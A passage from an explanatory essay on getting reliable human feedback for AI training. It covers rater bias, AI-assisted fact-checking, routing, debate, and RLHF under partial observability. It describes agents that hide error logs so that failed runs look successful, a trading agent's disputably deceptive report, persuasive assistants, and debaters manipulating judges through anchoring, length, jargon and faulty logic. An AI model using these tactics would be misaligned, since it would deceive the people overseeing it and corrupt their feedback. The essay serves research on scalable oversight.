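Suppose the detector flags 100 clicks, of which 80 are wrong and 20 are right. Giving each a beta of 0.05 reduces their net effect to that of three ordinary clicks in the wrong direction. If the developer instead asks again and counts the new answers in full, the result depends on how many raters correct themselves. If half of the 80 mistaken raters do and the 20 who were right keep their answers, 60 answers are right and 40 are wrong, a net effect of 20 clicks in the right direction. If only a quarter do, the net effect is 20 clicks in the wrong direction, which is much worse than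 reweighting. Under these assumptions, asking again is better than reweighting only if more than about 36% of the mistaken raters correct themselves.

A follow-up is most likely to work when it gives the rater new information, such as a source or the result of running a program. A tired rater may need only a break. Asking the same person again is less likely to correct anchoring, because they have already seen the misleading number, so the developer should ask somebody who hasn't. Reweighting is the practical choice when the raters are unavailable or there are too many flagged clicks to revisit.

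If the detector wrongly flags a careful rater who wanted a long answer, reweighting discards most of that person's judgment without their knowledge, whereas a follow-up lets them explain or repeat the choice. As with consider-the-opposite prompts, the developer should also send follow-ups after a random sample of unflagged choices, so that the follow-ups don't steer raters towards short answers. This would also test the detector, because if it is finding real mistakes, people should change flagged choices more often than unflagged ones.

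Horter and colleagues did not test follow-up questions. Ghosal and colleagues came closer, because their software used the fitted betas to choose whether to request a comparison or a demonstration next, but it did not revisit suspicious answers. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, studied unreliable feedback from small language models and people short of time. Their conclusion favours improving the labels, but it does not establish whether the original rater is the best person to improve them.

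A fair trial would randomly assign flagged clicks to either reweighting or a follow-up, then compare the resulting reward models on questions with known answers. It would also have to give both groups the same amount of raters' time. If following up on 100 clicks takes as long as making 100 new comparisons, the reweighting group should also get 100 new comparisons.

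## Giving the rater help from another AI system

Somebody has to find the new information that makes a follow-up question useful. A rater can take a minute to look up how long cooked rice keeps, but checking 400 lines of code or a summary of a court ruling could take hours and may need training the rater lacks. A developer might therefore give the rater a second AI system as an assistant to search for sources, point out errors or recommend a verdict. The assistant may correct the rater's mistakes, but it adds a new bias, called over-reliance, if raters accept its advice when it is wrong.

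*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, describes the general problem. A model produces text, code or actions whose quality someone could in theory establish, even if it isn't obvious at first. The model knows more about the task than the people rating it and any other AI systems that may advise them. The developer wants the model to produce good outputs despite the raters' limits. Because the agenda assumes that each output has a knowable quality, it fits the program that crashes on an empty list better than the choice between two kidney patients.

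### Pooling, discussion, time and questions

AISI lists several ways to get better judgments from people in this position as research questions. One is to pool the answers of several raters, perhaps giving more weight to confident ones. If each of three raters has an independent 65% chance of being right, the majority is right about 72% of the time. But pooling makes a shared bias worse. If each rater in the rice example picks the correct answer 40% of the time, a majority of three is right only about 35% of the time.

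Letting raters discuss an output before rating it might help, because someone who has noticed the wrong number of days can tell the others. In the retest by Charness and colleagues, people made the Linda error less often when they consulted each other. But a confident rater who is wrong can also persuade the others, and after a discussion the raters' answers are no longer independent.

A developer could also give raters more time to reflect, but would get fewer labels for the same money. If one rater taking three minutes costs as much as three raters taking one minute each, the slower rater has to be right more than 72% of the time to beat the majority in the first example. AISI notes that people do best when they decide quickly on choices that are either very easy or very hard, and asks whether raters of AI outputs do this.

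Finally, raters could question the model about its answer. A rater learns little from asking "Are you sure?" if the model would say yes whether or not its program worked. Asking what the program returns for an empty list is more useful, because the rater can check the reply by running the code. The agenda includes studying which questions work best and whether people tend to choose the most informative ones.

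### When advice helps

Whether an assistant helps depends on how often it is right and how the rater responds to it. For a question with two possible answers:

accuracy with help = a × g + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Here a is the assistant's accuracy, g is how often the rater's final answer matches good advice, and b is how often it matches bad advice. Suppose a rater working alone is right 70% of the time, whether or not the assistant would have been right. The table compares a deferential rater, who follows 90% of good advice and 60% of bad advice, with a selective rater, who follows 80% of good advice and 30% of bad advice.

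| Assistant's accuracy | Rater alone | Deferential rater with help | Selective rater with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 85% | 79% |
| 80% | 70% | 80% | 78% |
| 70% | 70% | 75% | 77% |
| 60% | 70% | 70% | 76% |
| 50% | 70% | 65% | 75% |

Help improves the deferential rater's accuracy only if the assistant is right more than 60% of the time. Above 80%, the developer would get better labels by using the assistant's verdicts directly. Only between those two figures is there what researchers call complementarity, where the rater and the assistant together do better than either alone.

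The selective rater benefits even from an assistant that is right only half the time, because bad advice does them no harm. They would have given the same wrong answer in 30% of those cases anyway. But the selective rater also rejects too much good advice, so they do worse than the deferential rater when the assistant is very accurate.

### Checking facts

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) measured these effects in raters checking whether sentences from an AI system were true. The 1,918 sentences came from replies that Google's Gemini gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained fact-checkers, three per sentence, supplied the correct labels. The raters in the experiments came from an online recruitment site and had no particular fact-checking skills.

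The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations, explain whether each claim was accurate and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict as the assistant's confidence.

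The assistant was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for a majority vote among raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the assistant was right only 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Sending those sentences to people and using the assistant's verdict for the rest, which is called routing, raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain was only 1.6 points because people's 10.8-point advantage applied to just 15% of the sentences. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

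### Nine kinds of help

Raters who take over the hardest sentences might still benefit from what the assistant found. To test this, Jain and colleagues divided raters into ten groups averaging 72 people each. One group worked without help, and each of the others saw a different display. Eight displays showed some combination of the search results, the selected quotations, the reasoning, the verdict and the confidence score. The ninth showed two complete outputs, one with the case that the sentence was accurate and the other with the case that it was inaccurate.

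The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences for no help and four of the displays.

| What raters saw | All sentences | Assistant's verdict right | Assistant's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
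| Two opposing outputs | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

The 45% is an estimate from the other two figures in its row. A caption in the paper gives the accuracy without help as 69.3%, but 67.3% fits the breakdown.

Raters' overall accuracy improved significantly only when the display showed search results and quotations without the assistant's reasoning and verdict. Like the selective rater in the earlier example, these raters did better when the assistant's verdict was right and not detectably worse when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict made raters more deferential. Their accuracy rose about 15 points on the sentences the assistant got right and fell about 16 on those it got wrong, so their overall gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

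Showing the verdict with only a confidence score also caused significant over-reliance. Showing the verdict alone lowered accuracy on the sentences the assistant got wrong. The drop narrowly missed significance, but this display may still cause over-reliance.

Raters may have done better with quotations because they had to work out for themselves what the quotations implied. The quotations may also have been sound even when the assistant drew the wrong conclusion from them. The experiment classified sentences by the assistant's final verdict, so it can't separate these explanations.

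All nine displays slowed raters down, and quotations slowed them more than some of the others did. A developer would have to compare the improvement with that from spending the same money on extra raters. Offering raters a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they reached at least 80% accuracy didn't reduce over-reliance on the display with reasoning and a verdict.

### Raters who improve with practice

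Jain and colleagues then collected more answers from raters who saw quotations, so that several people could vote on each sentence. With this help, routing reached 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% for the earlier unassisted raters. But people from all the previous experiments could take part, and the researchers acknowledge that practice may have contributed to the improvement.

By a later round, unassisted raters had improved from 67.3% to 74.1% on the low-confidence sentences. Routing with majority votes now reached 90.3% without help and 90.5% with quotations, a negligible difference. The full display, including the verdict and confidence score, lowered raters' accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. This suggests that as raters improved, they had less to gain from the assistant's good advice and more to lose from its bad advice. A developer who tests an assistant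 on new raters would therefore have to test it again once those raters gain experience.

### Deception, safety and other tasks

Fact-checking suits an assistant that can search the web. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a project that Rishub Jain also led, tested a wider range of judgments. Its 3,957 questions came from eight datasets and included whether an AI system's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task and which of two replies a user had preferred. The researchers analysed 35,613 judgments from 416 people and usually took the most common answer among three raters.

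Without help, these three-person committees were right 62.5% of the time, and the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 65.3% of the time. They often erred on different questions, with only the committee right on 12.7% and only Sonnet right on 15.5%. A perfect router, which always chose a correct answer if either source had one, would have been right 78.0% of the time. On the questions set aside for testing, perfect routing would have reached 79.1% when pairing Sonnet with people, compared with 74.9% when pairing it with a second model, Gemini 3 Flash.

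The researchers tried two kinds of help. In the first, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers with short reasons, in random order and without confidence scores. In the second, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

| | Committee without help | Sonnet's candidate answers | Gemini's smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|
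| Accuracy on all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy when Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | |
| Accuracy when Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | | 21.8% |

The changes in overall accuracy were small because much larger gains and losses offset each other. With candidate answers, raters gained 7.3 points on the 65.3% of questions that Sonnet got right and lost 16.1 points on the 34.7% it got wrong, for a net loss of 0.8 points. With Gemini's smaller questions, they gained 11.5 points on the questions Gemini got right, which outweighed their losses on the rest. In both cases, raters corrected fewer of the model's mistakes, and those corrections are what a developer most needs from them. On detailed unsafe plans for a household robot, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with smaller questions, although it rose on safe plans.

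The effect also varied widely between tasks. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when it is appropriate to treat groups differently. On a set of factual questions, candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points. Sonnet wrote these answers without a search tool. A plausible wrong name may have discouraged raters from looking further, but the researchers don't know which raters used the web.

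Offering several candidates didn't do much to prevent over-reliance. In two datasets, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% and 16% of the time. Gemini's method often left raters little to do. On questions about different cultures, it filled in 96% of the smaller questions.

These figures come from separate rounds of data collection, and Shi and colleagues can't establish that they assigned people to the different kinds of help at random, so some of the differences could reflect who took part. They also found that, on one dataset, older responses had raised the number of votes per question in the unassisted group to about seven, compared with three in the assisted groups. The extra votes made unassisted raters look better, so the researchers removed the older responses.

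### A deceptive report?

In one question, an AI trading agent received repeated insider tips about a merger, bought the shares and reported to its manager. The report mentioned the tips but added, "I have not acted directly on the insider information". Raters had to say whether the report was deceptive. The dataset's answer was no, because the agent had disclosed the tips' role in the trade.

All three unassisted raters agreed with the dataset, with stated confidence of 75%, 75% and 50%. Three other raters saw Sonnet's two candidates: that the report was deceptive because the agent tried to hide the real reason for the trade, and that it was not deceptive, because the agent had partly disclosed that reason. All three chose the first, which Sonnet favoured, but with confidence of 50%, 25% and 50%, they were less sure on average than the unassisted raters.

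The dataset's answer is disputable, since an agent that buys shares after a tip and denies acting on it could reasonably count as deceptive. But the example shows how helping raters can undo the benefit of routing questions to them. Sonnet's confidence was low enough for a router to send the question to people. Without help, they would have given the answer the dataset counts as correct, but with help they would have repeated Sonnet's answer.

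Routing achieved little of the possible improvement. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help. Even when they chose the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. Some rules did better, and combining Sonnet with unassisted committees raised accuracy across the whole test set from 67.0% to about 68%. Routers missed many corrections that people could have supplied because Sonnet and Gemini were often confident when wrong. In 39 cases, people correctly judged that a robot should refuse an unsafe task, but Sonnet approved the task in every sampled answer, so a router that relied on agreement among those answers kept Sonnet's judgment.

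### Persuasive assistants

A more persuasive assistant makes raters follow both its good and bad advice more often. If they follow all of it, their accuracy equals the assistant's, and collecting their judgments adds no information.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) suggests that AI systems can already be very persuasive. In one experiment, people rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, then had a text conversation with either an AI system or a human persuader. Human persuaders in the research included professional canvassers and elite debaters, and one experiment measured donations. The AI out-persuaded the experts, even though the researchers offered the most persuasive humans large cash incentives and time to prepare.

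The policy positions had no correct answers, so the experiments can't show whether people would accept false claims about an output they were rating. A rater can also run a program or open a source, which someone discussing a policy might not do. But the results give developers reason to be careful about how they train an assistant. If training rewards the assistant whenever raters accept its advice, it will learn to be convincing even when it is wrong. Developers could instead reward it for how accurate raters become on questions with known answers.

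### Debate

In debate, two persuasive AI systems argue for opposite answers and attack each other's claims, and a human judge picks a winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018, hoping that rewarding the winner would train systems to argue for the truth.

The proposal depends on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood. Suppose one system claims that the program for averaging numbers always works. The other can reply that the program crashes on an empty list, and the judge can confirm this by running it on one, even if they would never have thought to try. A system defending a false answer has to explain away every such flaw, while its opponent only needs to find one that the judge can recognise.

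Early experiments gave this idea some support. In their review of earlier work, Jain and colleagues report that debate helped when the debaters knew something the judge didn't. When both had the same information, debate helped little, and extra rounds of argument didn't help further.

AISI also describes human trials by OpenAI in 2020 in which dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or arguments whose flaws were hard to find. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed cross-examination as a remedy for ambiguity, but AISI notes that more recent experiments with people haven't used it. AISI also calls for human trials of a newer version, prover-estimator debate, which theoretical work suggests can sometimes avoid the problem of hidden flaws.

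In the fact-checking study, the display with two opposing outputs was a simple form of debate. It didn't cause over-reliance, but it didn't improve accuracy, and raters may have ignored it. It had twice as much text as the next longest display, and the researchers had not trained the assistant to argue both sides.

### Manipulating the judge

A debater who can't win on the evidence might still win by exploiting the judge's biases. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) tested this with four short detective stories. In each debate, one language model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both could use all the evidence in the story, but the judges saw only the debate. The models took turns describing the scene, making their arguments and responding to each other.

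The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments and responses to exploit one of four weaknesses:

- Anchoring, by changing where information appeared so that an early claim would influence later judgments.
- A preference for length, by making the argument longer.
- Failure to notice faulty logic, such as the claim that one event caused another because it came first.
- Trust in jargon, by using technical or legal-sounding language that added nothing of substance.

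Each story had one debate without manipulation. For each of the four techniques, the researchers wrote two versions that manipulated the culprit's accuser and two that manipulated the other side. This gave 17 debates per story and 68 in total. The analysis covered 369 people, who each judged one debate and earned a small bonus for naming the real culprit.

Manipulating the judge shifted verdicts towards the side that did it by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimated shifts were 11.1 points for length, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for faulty logic. None of these was statistically significant alone, and the study found no evidence that they differed in size. The results therefore support an effect across the four techniques taken together, but don't show which of them work.

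Liu and colleagues also selected debates that were likely to produce an effect. Six language models judged each manipulated debate, and the researchers generated a new version unless at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Without this selection, the manipulation might have had a smaller effect on people. A system that learned by winning debates would also tend to keep techniques that worked, but the study didn't test whether training produces the ones used here.

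Some of the shift may have been reasonable. The longer arguments contained an extra supporting reason, so judges may have responded to that reason and not just to the length.

The paper's title also claims more about debate than the experiment can show. Every participant judged a debate, and no group read the story alone or heard from a single adviser, so the study can't show whether debate protects judges or does harm. Debate would still protect judges if manipulation shifts verdicts by 8.6 points in a debate but would shift them by 20 with one adviser. It would do harm if it makes people easier to manipulate than they would be when reading the evidence themselves.

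The overall accuracy is hard to interpret for the same reason. Judges named the real culprit 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% of the time when the accuser spoke second, so they were right in only about half of all cases. The researchers had chosen the innocent suspect whom readers of each story most often blamed, and without a comparison group it is unclear whether debate made these puzzles easier or harder. Speaking order may not explain the gap between 63% and 41%, because the culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, and the two pairs of stories may have differed in difficulty.

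### Helping the judge resist

Judges who noticed the manipulation seemed less affected by it. Of the 88 judges who correctly identified the manipulated side, 48% had voted for it, compared with 63% of the others. But Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, so judges who had rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased. Warning judges in advance might therefore help less than these figures suggest.

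Judges who wrote about physical evidence when explaining their decisions were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on other matters, such as motive or opportunity. The quotations in the fact-checking study also gave people something concrete to assess for themselves. But the difference in the judges' accuracy may have arisen because the four mysteries depended on physical clues, or because more skilled judges were more likely to mention them.

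Liu and colleagues suggest asking judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they choose a winner. For raters with a single assistant, Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which over-reliance fell when people had to make a decision before seeing the advice. A developer who records raters' decisions before and after the advice can also see how often raters abandon a correct answer after reading bad advice, at least on questions with known answers.

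## When both the person and the system lack information

An assistant can only point a rater to evidence the assistant itself can see. Suppose an AI agent installs software on a company's servers, and a rater judges its work from the log. If the agent switched off error messages halfway through, the log looks the same whether the installation worked or failed, so even a careful, well-rested rater could approve a failed installation.

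This rater's approval can differ from the reward that the developer wants to learn for three reasons. The rater doesn't see everything that happened (partial observability). The system lacks information about what the rater believes happened in the part they didn't see. And the system's list of possible human goals and errors may not include the rater's actual goal or error.

### Rewarding what looks good

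In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse what RLHF learns from raters who see only part of what happened. In their model, as in the standard preference model, the rater tends to pick the option with the higher value. The only change is that this value is an average over everything that might have happened, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each possibility is.

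On the servers, suppose an honest run, in which the agent does part of the job and reports the rest as unfinished, is worth 5. A complete installation is worth 10, and a run that fails and hides its error log is worth −5. The rater sees an empty error log and thinks there is a 0.8 probability that it means success, so they value the run at:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7

With a beta of 1, the rater picks the hidden failure over the honest run with probability logistic(7 − 5), or about 88%. Ordinary RLHF assumes the rater saw everything, so it gives the hidden failure a reward of 7 and trains the agent to prefer it. Lang and colleagues prove that if the same events always produce the same log, RLHF with unlimited comparisons favours whatever looks best to the rater on average.

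The rater's belief may be reasonable at first. If 80% of empty logs come from successful runs, 7 is the right average value for an empty log. But training changes how the agent behaves. If 60% of empty logs later conceal a failure, their average value drops to 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−5) = 1, while a rater who hasn't noticed the change still values them at 7. A perfect reasoner who always knew exactly how the agent behaved would not have this problem, but Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic.

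### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Here the rater overestimates the true worth of the hidden failure by 12 points and underestimates that of a successful run with an empty log by 3.

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing an agent's behaviour with the best possible behaviour. In deceptive inflation, the agent looks better to the rater and increases the rater's average overestimation. In overjustification, it reduces the rater's average underestimation but produces less real value. As an example of overjustification, suppose a quiet success is worth 10, but a distrustful rater values it at 1 because they think an empty log means success with a probability of only 0.4. The agent could instead print thousands of lines proving that the installation worked. If the nuisance of reading them reduces the run's value to 7, training will still favour the long log, because the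 rater values it at 7 and the quiet success at only 1.

The theorem that links the two covers cases where RLHF settles on behaviour that isn't truly the best, and where the truly best behaviour isn't among those that look best. The learned behaviour must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is a simple identity:

how good it looks = true value + average overestimation − average underestimation

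The learned behaviour looks better to the person than the best behaviour but is worth less, so the person must overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. It counts as deceptive inflation if it looks better and the person overestimates it more, and as overjustification if it is worth less and the person underestimates it less. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

Telling raters to be more suspicious doesn't reliably help. In one of the paper's examples, an agent earns 1 point for installing graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. A visible failure loses 5 points and a hidden one loses 5 + r, where r is how much the rater dislikes the hiding. If the rater sees an empty log and suspects a hidden failure with probability s, the expected loss is s × (5 + r). Hiding a failure therefore looks better to the rater than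 showing it whenever s is below 5/(5 + r). If r is 1, the rater must think a hidden failure is at least 83% likely to remove the incentive to hide.

But that much suspicion also penalises an agent that sensibly stops after installing the drivers. If CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing correctly, stopping is worth 1 and trying is worth −2.5 on average. A rater with a suspicion of 0.9 scores stopping at 1 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.4, so training makes the agent try.

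### Recovering the reward from known beliefs

If the rater's beliefs are known, a system can sometimes infer the right reward. In the server example, if the rater's belief is known to be 0.8 and a visible success is known to be worth 10, the system can solve 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × F = 7 for F, the value of a hidden failure. This gives F = −5, so the system can infer that hidden failures are bad even though the rater usually approves them.

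Lang and colleagues prove exactly when this works. They assume that the system knows the rater's beliefs, that the rater follows the modified preference model, and that there are enough comparisons to measure every choice probability. The feedback then determines the value of every run, up to a constant that doesn't affect the ranking, unless there is ambiguity. Ambiguity is their term for changes to the rewards that alter the value of at least one run but average out to zero under the rater's beliefs, whatever the rater sees, so the feedback can't reveal them.

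Suppose the rater knows that an installation succeeded but can't tell whether the agent had switched off error messages, and thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. If they value the run at 10, both kinds of success could be worth 10, or a success with messages on could be worth 0 and one with messages off 20. Either pair of values fits every choice the rater makes. A system that settled on the second pair would switch off error messages whenever it could.

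The researchers tested this with simulated raters in the CUDA example and in another where the agent installs Python and then, optionally, the NumPy package. By default, a successful NumPy installation leaves nothing in the log. The table compares ordinary RLHF with a version that models the rater's beliefs.

| Rater's belief when the log doesn't mention the second package | Best behaviour | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF that models beliefs |
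|---|---|---|---|
| 50% that CUDA failed and the agent hid it | Install with visible errors | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| 90% that CUDA failed and the agent hid it | Stop after the drivers | Tries to install CUDA | Stops |
| 90% that NumPy installed quietly | Install quietly | Skips NumPy | Installs quietly |
| 10% that NumPy installed quietly | Install quietly | Prints a long log | Installs quietly |

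Modelling the beliefs led to the best behaviour in three of the four cases. Both CUDA cases contain the ambiguity about error messages, so Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second row to luck. The NumPy cases have no ambiguity, and the feedback is enough.

The system will rarely know a person's beliefs exactly. Another of the paper's theorems shows that, if there is no ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in the assumed beliefs leads to only a small error in the inferred values. The effect of a given error depends on the situation. In the server example, assuming a belief of 0.79 instead of 0.8 changes the inferred value of a hidden failure from −5 to about −4.3. If the rater's true belief were 0.98, assuming 0.97 would change it from −5 to 0, because feedback from a rater who is almost sure of success contains very little information about the value of failure.

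### Beliefs about what matters

Lang and colleagues suggest modelling people's expectations about the features they care about, such as whether the installation worked, because nobody has a probability in mind for every sequence of events that could happen on a server. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this idea into a general theory. Its model consists of a list of features, how strongly each is actually present in each run, how strongly the person believes it is present given what they saw, and any limits on the reward that the designer knows in advance. To keep the theory simple, the main analysis assumes that the system sees the person's scores directly instead of inferring them from choices.

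On the servers, let the two features be success and hidden failure. When the log shows a success, the rater believes in the features (1, 0). When it is empty, they believe in (0.8, 0.2). A hidden failure really has the features (0, 1), which the rater never believes they are looking at. The system can still build it from the two beliefs:

5 × (0.8, 0.2) − 4 × (1, 0) = (0, 1)

Applying the same sum to the scores gives 5 × 7 − 4 × 10 = −5. The paper calls a belief model complete if the scores determine the value of every run, which is guaranteed whenever every run's real features can be built in this way. The multiplication also magnifies errors, since raising the score of 7 by 0.5 would raise the result by 2.5, from −5 to −2.5.

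Prior knowledge can make up for not knowing what a rater believes. In the CUDA example, a designer who knows that a success is worth the same with error messages on or off can rule out the pair 0 and 20. Choosing a belief model is harder, because many models fit the same feedback. A trivial one has a single feature, "goodness", but specifying how much of it each run contains requires already knowing the reward. A useful belief model has to be easier to specify than the reward. The paper proposes that large pretrained AI models could help specify a belief model. The inferred reward would then depend on how well those AI models predict what raters believe.

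### Adding a bias and a wrong model

So far, the rater's score has followed from their beliefs. Now suppose the rater would still say, if asked, that an empty log means success with probability 0.8, but ignores what is missing when scoring. They then value the run at 10 and pick it over the honest run 99.3% of the time.

This rater treats an empty log like a visible success, as (1, 0). No multiple of (1, 0) gives (0, 1), so the belief model is no longer complete. The rater would give the same score whether a hidden failure was worth −5 or −5,000, so even a system that understood the bias perfectly couldn't learn the value of a hidden failure from these scores.

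Suppose a system doesn't know about the bias and wrongly assumes that the rater's belief in success is 0.3. If a hidden failure is worth −5, the system predicts that the rater will value an empty log at 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−5) = −0.5 and pick it over the honest run about 0.4% of the time. But the rater picks the empty log almost every time. If the system keeps its assumed belief and knows that success is worth 10, it can explain this only by solving 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × F = 10, which makes a hidden failure worth 10. The system wrongly concludes that the rater suspected a failure and didn't mind.

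| Rater's score for an empty log | What the system assumes | Inferred value of a hidden failure |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (no bias) | The rater saw everything | 7 |
| 7 (no bias) | Belief of 0.3 | 5.7 |
| 7 (no bias) | Belief of 0.8 | −5 |
| 10 (biased) | The rater saw everything | 10 |
| 10 (biased) | Belief of 0.3 | 10 |
| 10 (biased) | Belief of 0.8 | 10 |

Learning the rater's true belief corrects the estimate when there is no bias, but makes no difference when there is. With bias, the system still assigns a hidden failure twice the value of an honest run.

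### The open problem

Researchers have partial answers to each of the three gaps, but no general method for a biased person and a mistaken system that both lack information. The difficulty can be put as an argument:

1. A person's answer depends on their goals, their beliefs about what happened and their biases.
2. The system sees only the answer, and interprets it through its own model of the person, which may be wrong.
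3. Many combinations of goals, beliefs and biases fit the same answers.
4. Another question helps only if those combinations predict different answers to it, and only if the system is considering the true combination.

If all four are right, asking more questions can't by itself guarantee that the system learns the right reward.

Answers depend on goals, beliefs and biases, but describing them this way suggests that the person already has a complete goal. Maya's first answer in the interview about cooking questions, for instance, was incomplete. A system that assumed she already knew her full reward might have asked if she was sure, received a "yes" and stopped without looking for exceptions. An unfinished goal makes the problem harder, because there may be no settled value for any combination of goals, beliefs and biases to include.

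The system can have information beyond the person's answer. In Lang and colleagues' model, this includes whether the agent hid the error log, but not how the rater interpreted the empty one. People can also choose their answers to teach the system. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that when a person is still learning which option is best, a code shared with the system can achieve the best possible learning, but results can be arbitrarily poor if the two use different codes. For instance, a rater might reject an empty log to mean "show me the errors", while the system records a dislike of short logs.

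The number of combinations that fit depends on the data. At least three fit the rater who picks the empty log 99.3% of the time. The rater may hate hidden failures but ignore missing evidence, hate them but feel certain that this run succeeded, or not mind them at all. The proofs about bandit users gave a similar result for people who misperceive outcomes. But Lang and colleagues' theorem shows that the feedback can leave only one possibility if the system knows the rater's beliefs and the model includes all of the rater's biases.

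We can check the last premise with numbers. Suppose the system considers only two explanations, neither of which includes a bias. In the first, a hidden failure is worth −5 and the rater's belief is 0.8, which predicts that they pick the empty log 88% of the time. In the second, a hidden failure is worth 10, which predicts 99.3%. The biased rater picks the empty log in 99 of 100 comparisons. If the system started with even odds, it now favours the second explanation, which is wrong, by more than 8,000 to 1. Adding the true explanation, which includes the bias, wouldn't let the system tell which of the two is right, because both predict 99.3%.

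Showing the rater the hidden error log separates the two values. If a known failure is worth −5 to them, they will almost always choose the honest run, and if it is worth 10, they will choose it less than 1% of the time. This also shows that the premise is slightly stronger than necessary. A system that has never considered the bias could still learn from this question that hidden failures are worth −5, even though its explanation would be wrong.

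Interactive elicitation can't correct for something that the person cares about but the system has no way to represent. Hadfield-Menell shows that when a robot's preference model leaves out something like that, the robot keeps taking worse actions with some positive probability indefinitely. The loss can also be unlimited when the listed and unlisted goals compete for the same resources. Suppose an agent has ten hours to divide between installing packages and making backups, and the true value is ln(hours on packages) + ln(hours on backups). The best split is five hours each. If the reward lists only packages, the agent will move as close as it can to ten hours on packages, and the value of the backups will fall without limit. He proposes letting the person keep revising the incentives, and penalising the agent for its impact on the world.

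### Do raters approve hidden failures?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known experiment with people. Its raters could in principle check everything, but had little time. For reading questions, 35 people had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of about 5,000 tokens. For programming, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could write tests for it. The study sampled 250 questions for each task and compared small language models before and after RLHF.

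| Task and reward used in training | Wrong judgments before | Wrong judgments after | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the outputs were correct. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests the raters tried. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so lower effort doesn't explain the higher approval.

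Later work has weakened the claim that ordinary RLHF caused this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models in the reading task never received the story. The language model received so little of it during training that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. Training could therefore reward arguments only for sounding right, whether or not the answers were correct. The original study's first author told them that human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other ways to check the arguments.

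When both models received the full story and a newer language model reasoned step by step, accuracy in the setting with the general reward model rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the same newer model and step-by-step reasoning but a shortened story, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the failure to improve, but not all of the original result.

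Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, and they still consider the general risk real. Wen and colleagues' measurements of how people judged those particular models also stand. Together, the studies suggest that a model can learn to be right when its reward depends on the evidence, but may otherwise learn only to be convincing.

### Asking what the rater thinks happened

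A developer could ask for beliefs and values separately. Before scoring the overnight run, the rater would estimate the chance that the installation worked. If the rater says 80% and gives a score of 7, the score is consistent with the unbiased model. A rater who says 80% and gives a 10 either ignores missing evidence or doesn't mind hidden failures. The developer can find out which by showing the rater a visible failure and seeing how they score it.

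The question may also change the score, because it reminds the rater that some information is missing. That would help if it removed the bias, but scores collected without the question would still be biased. A developer could measure the effect by asking a random half of the raters before they give a score and the other half afterwards.

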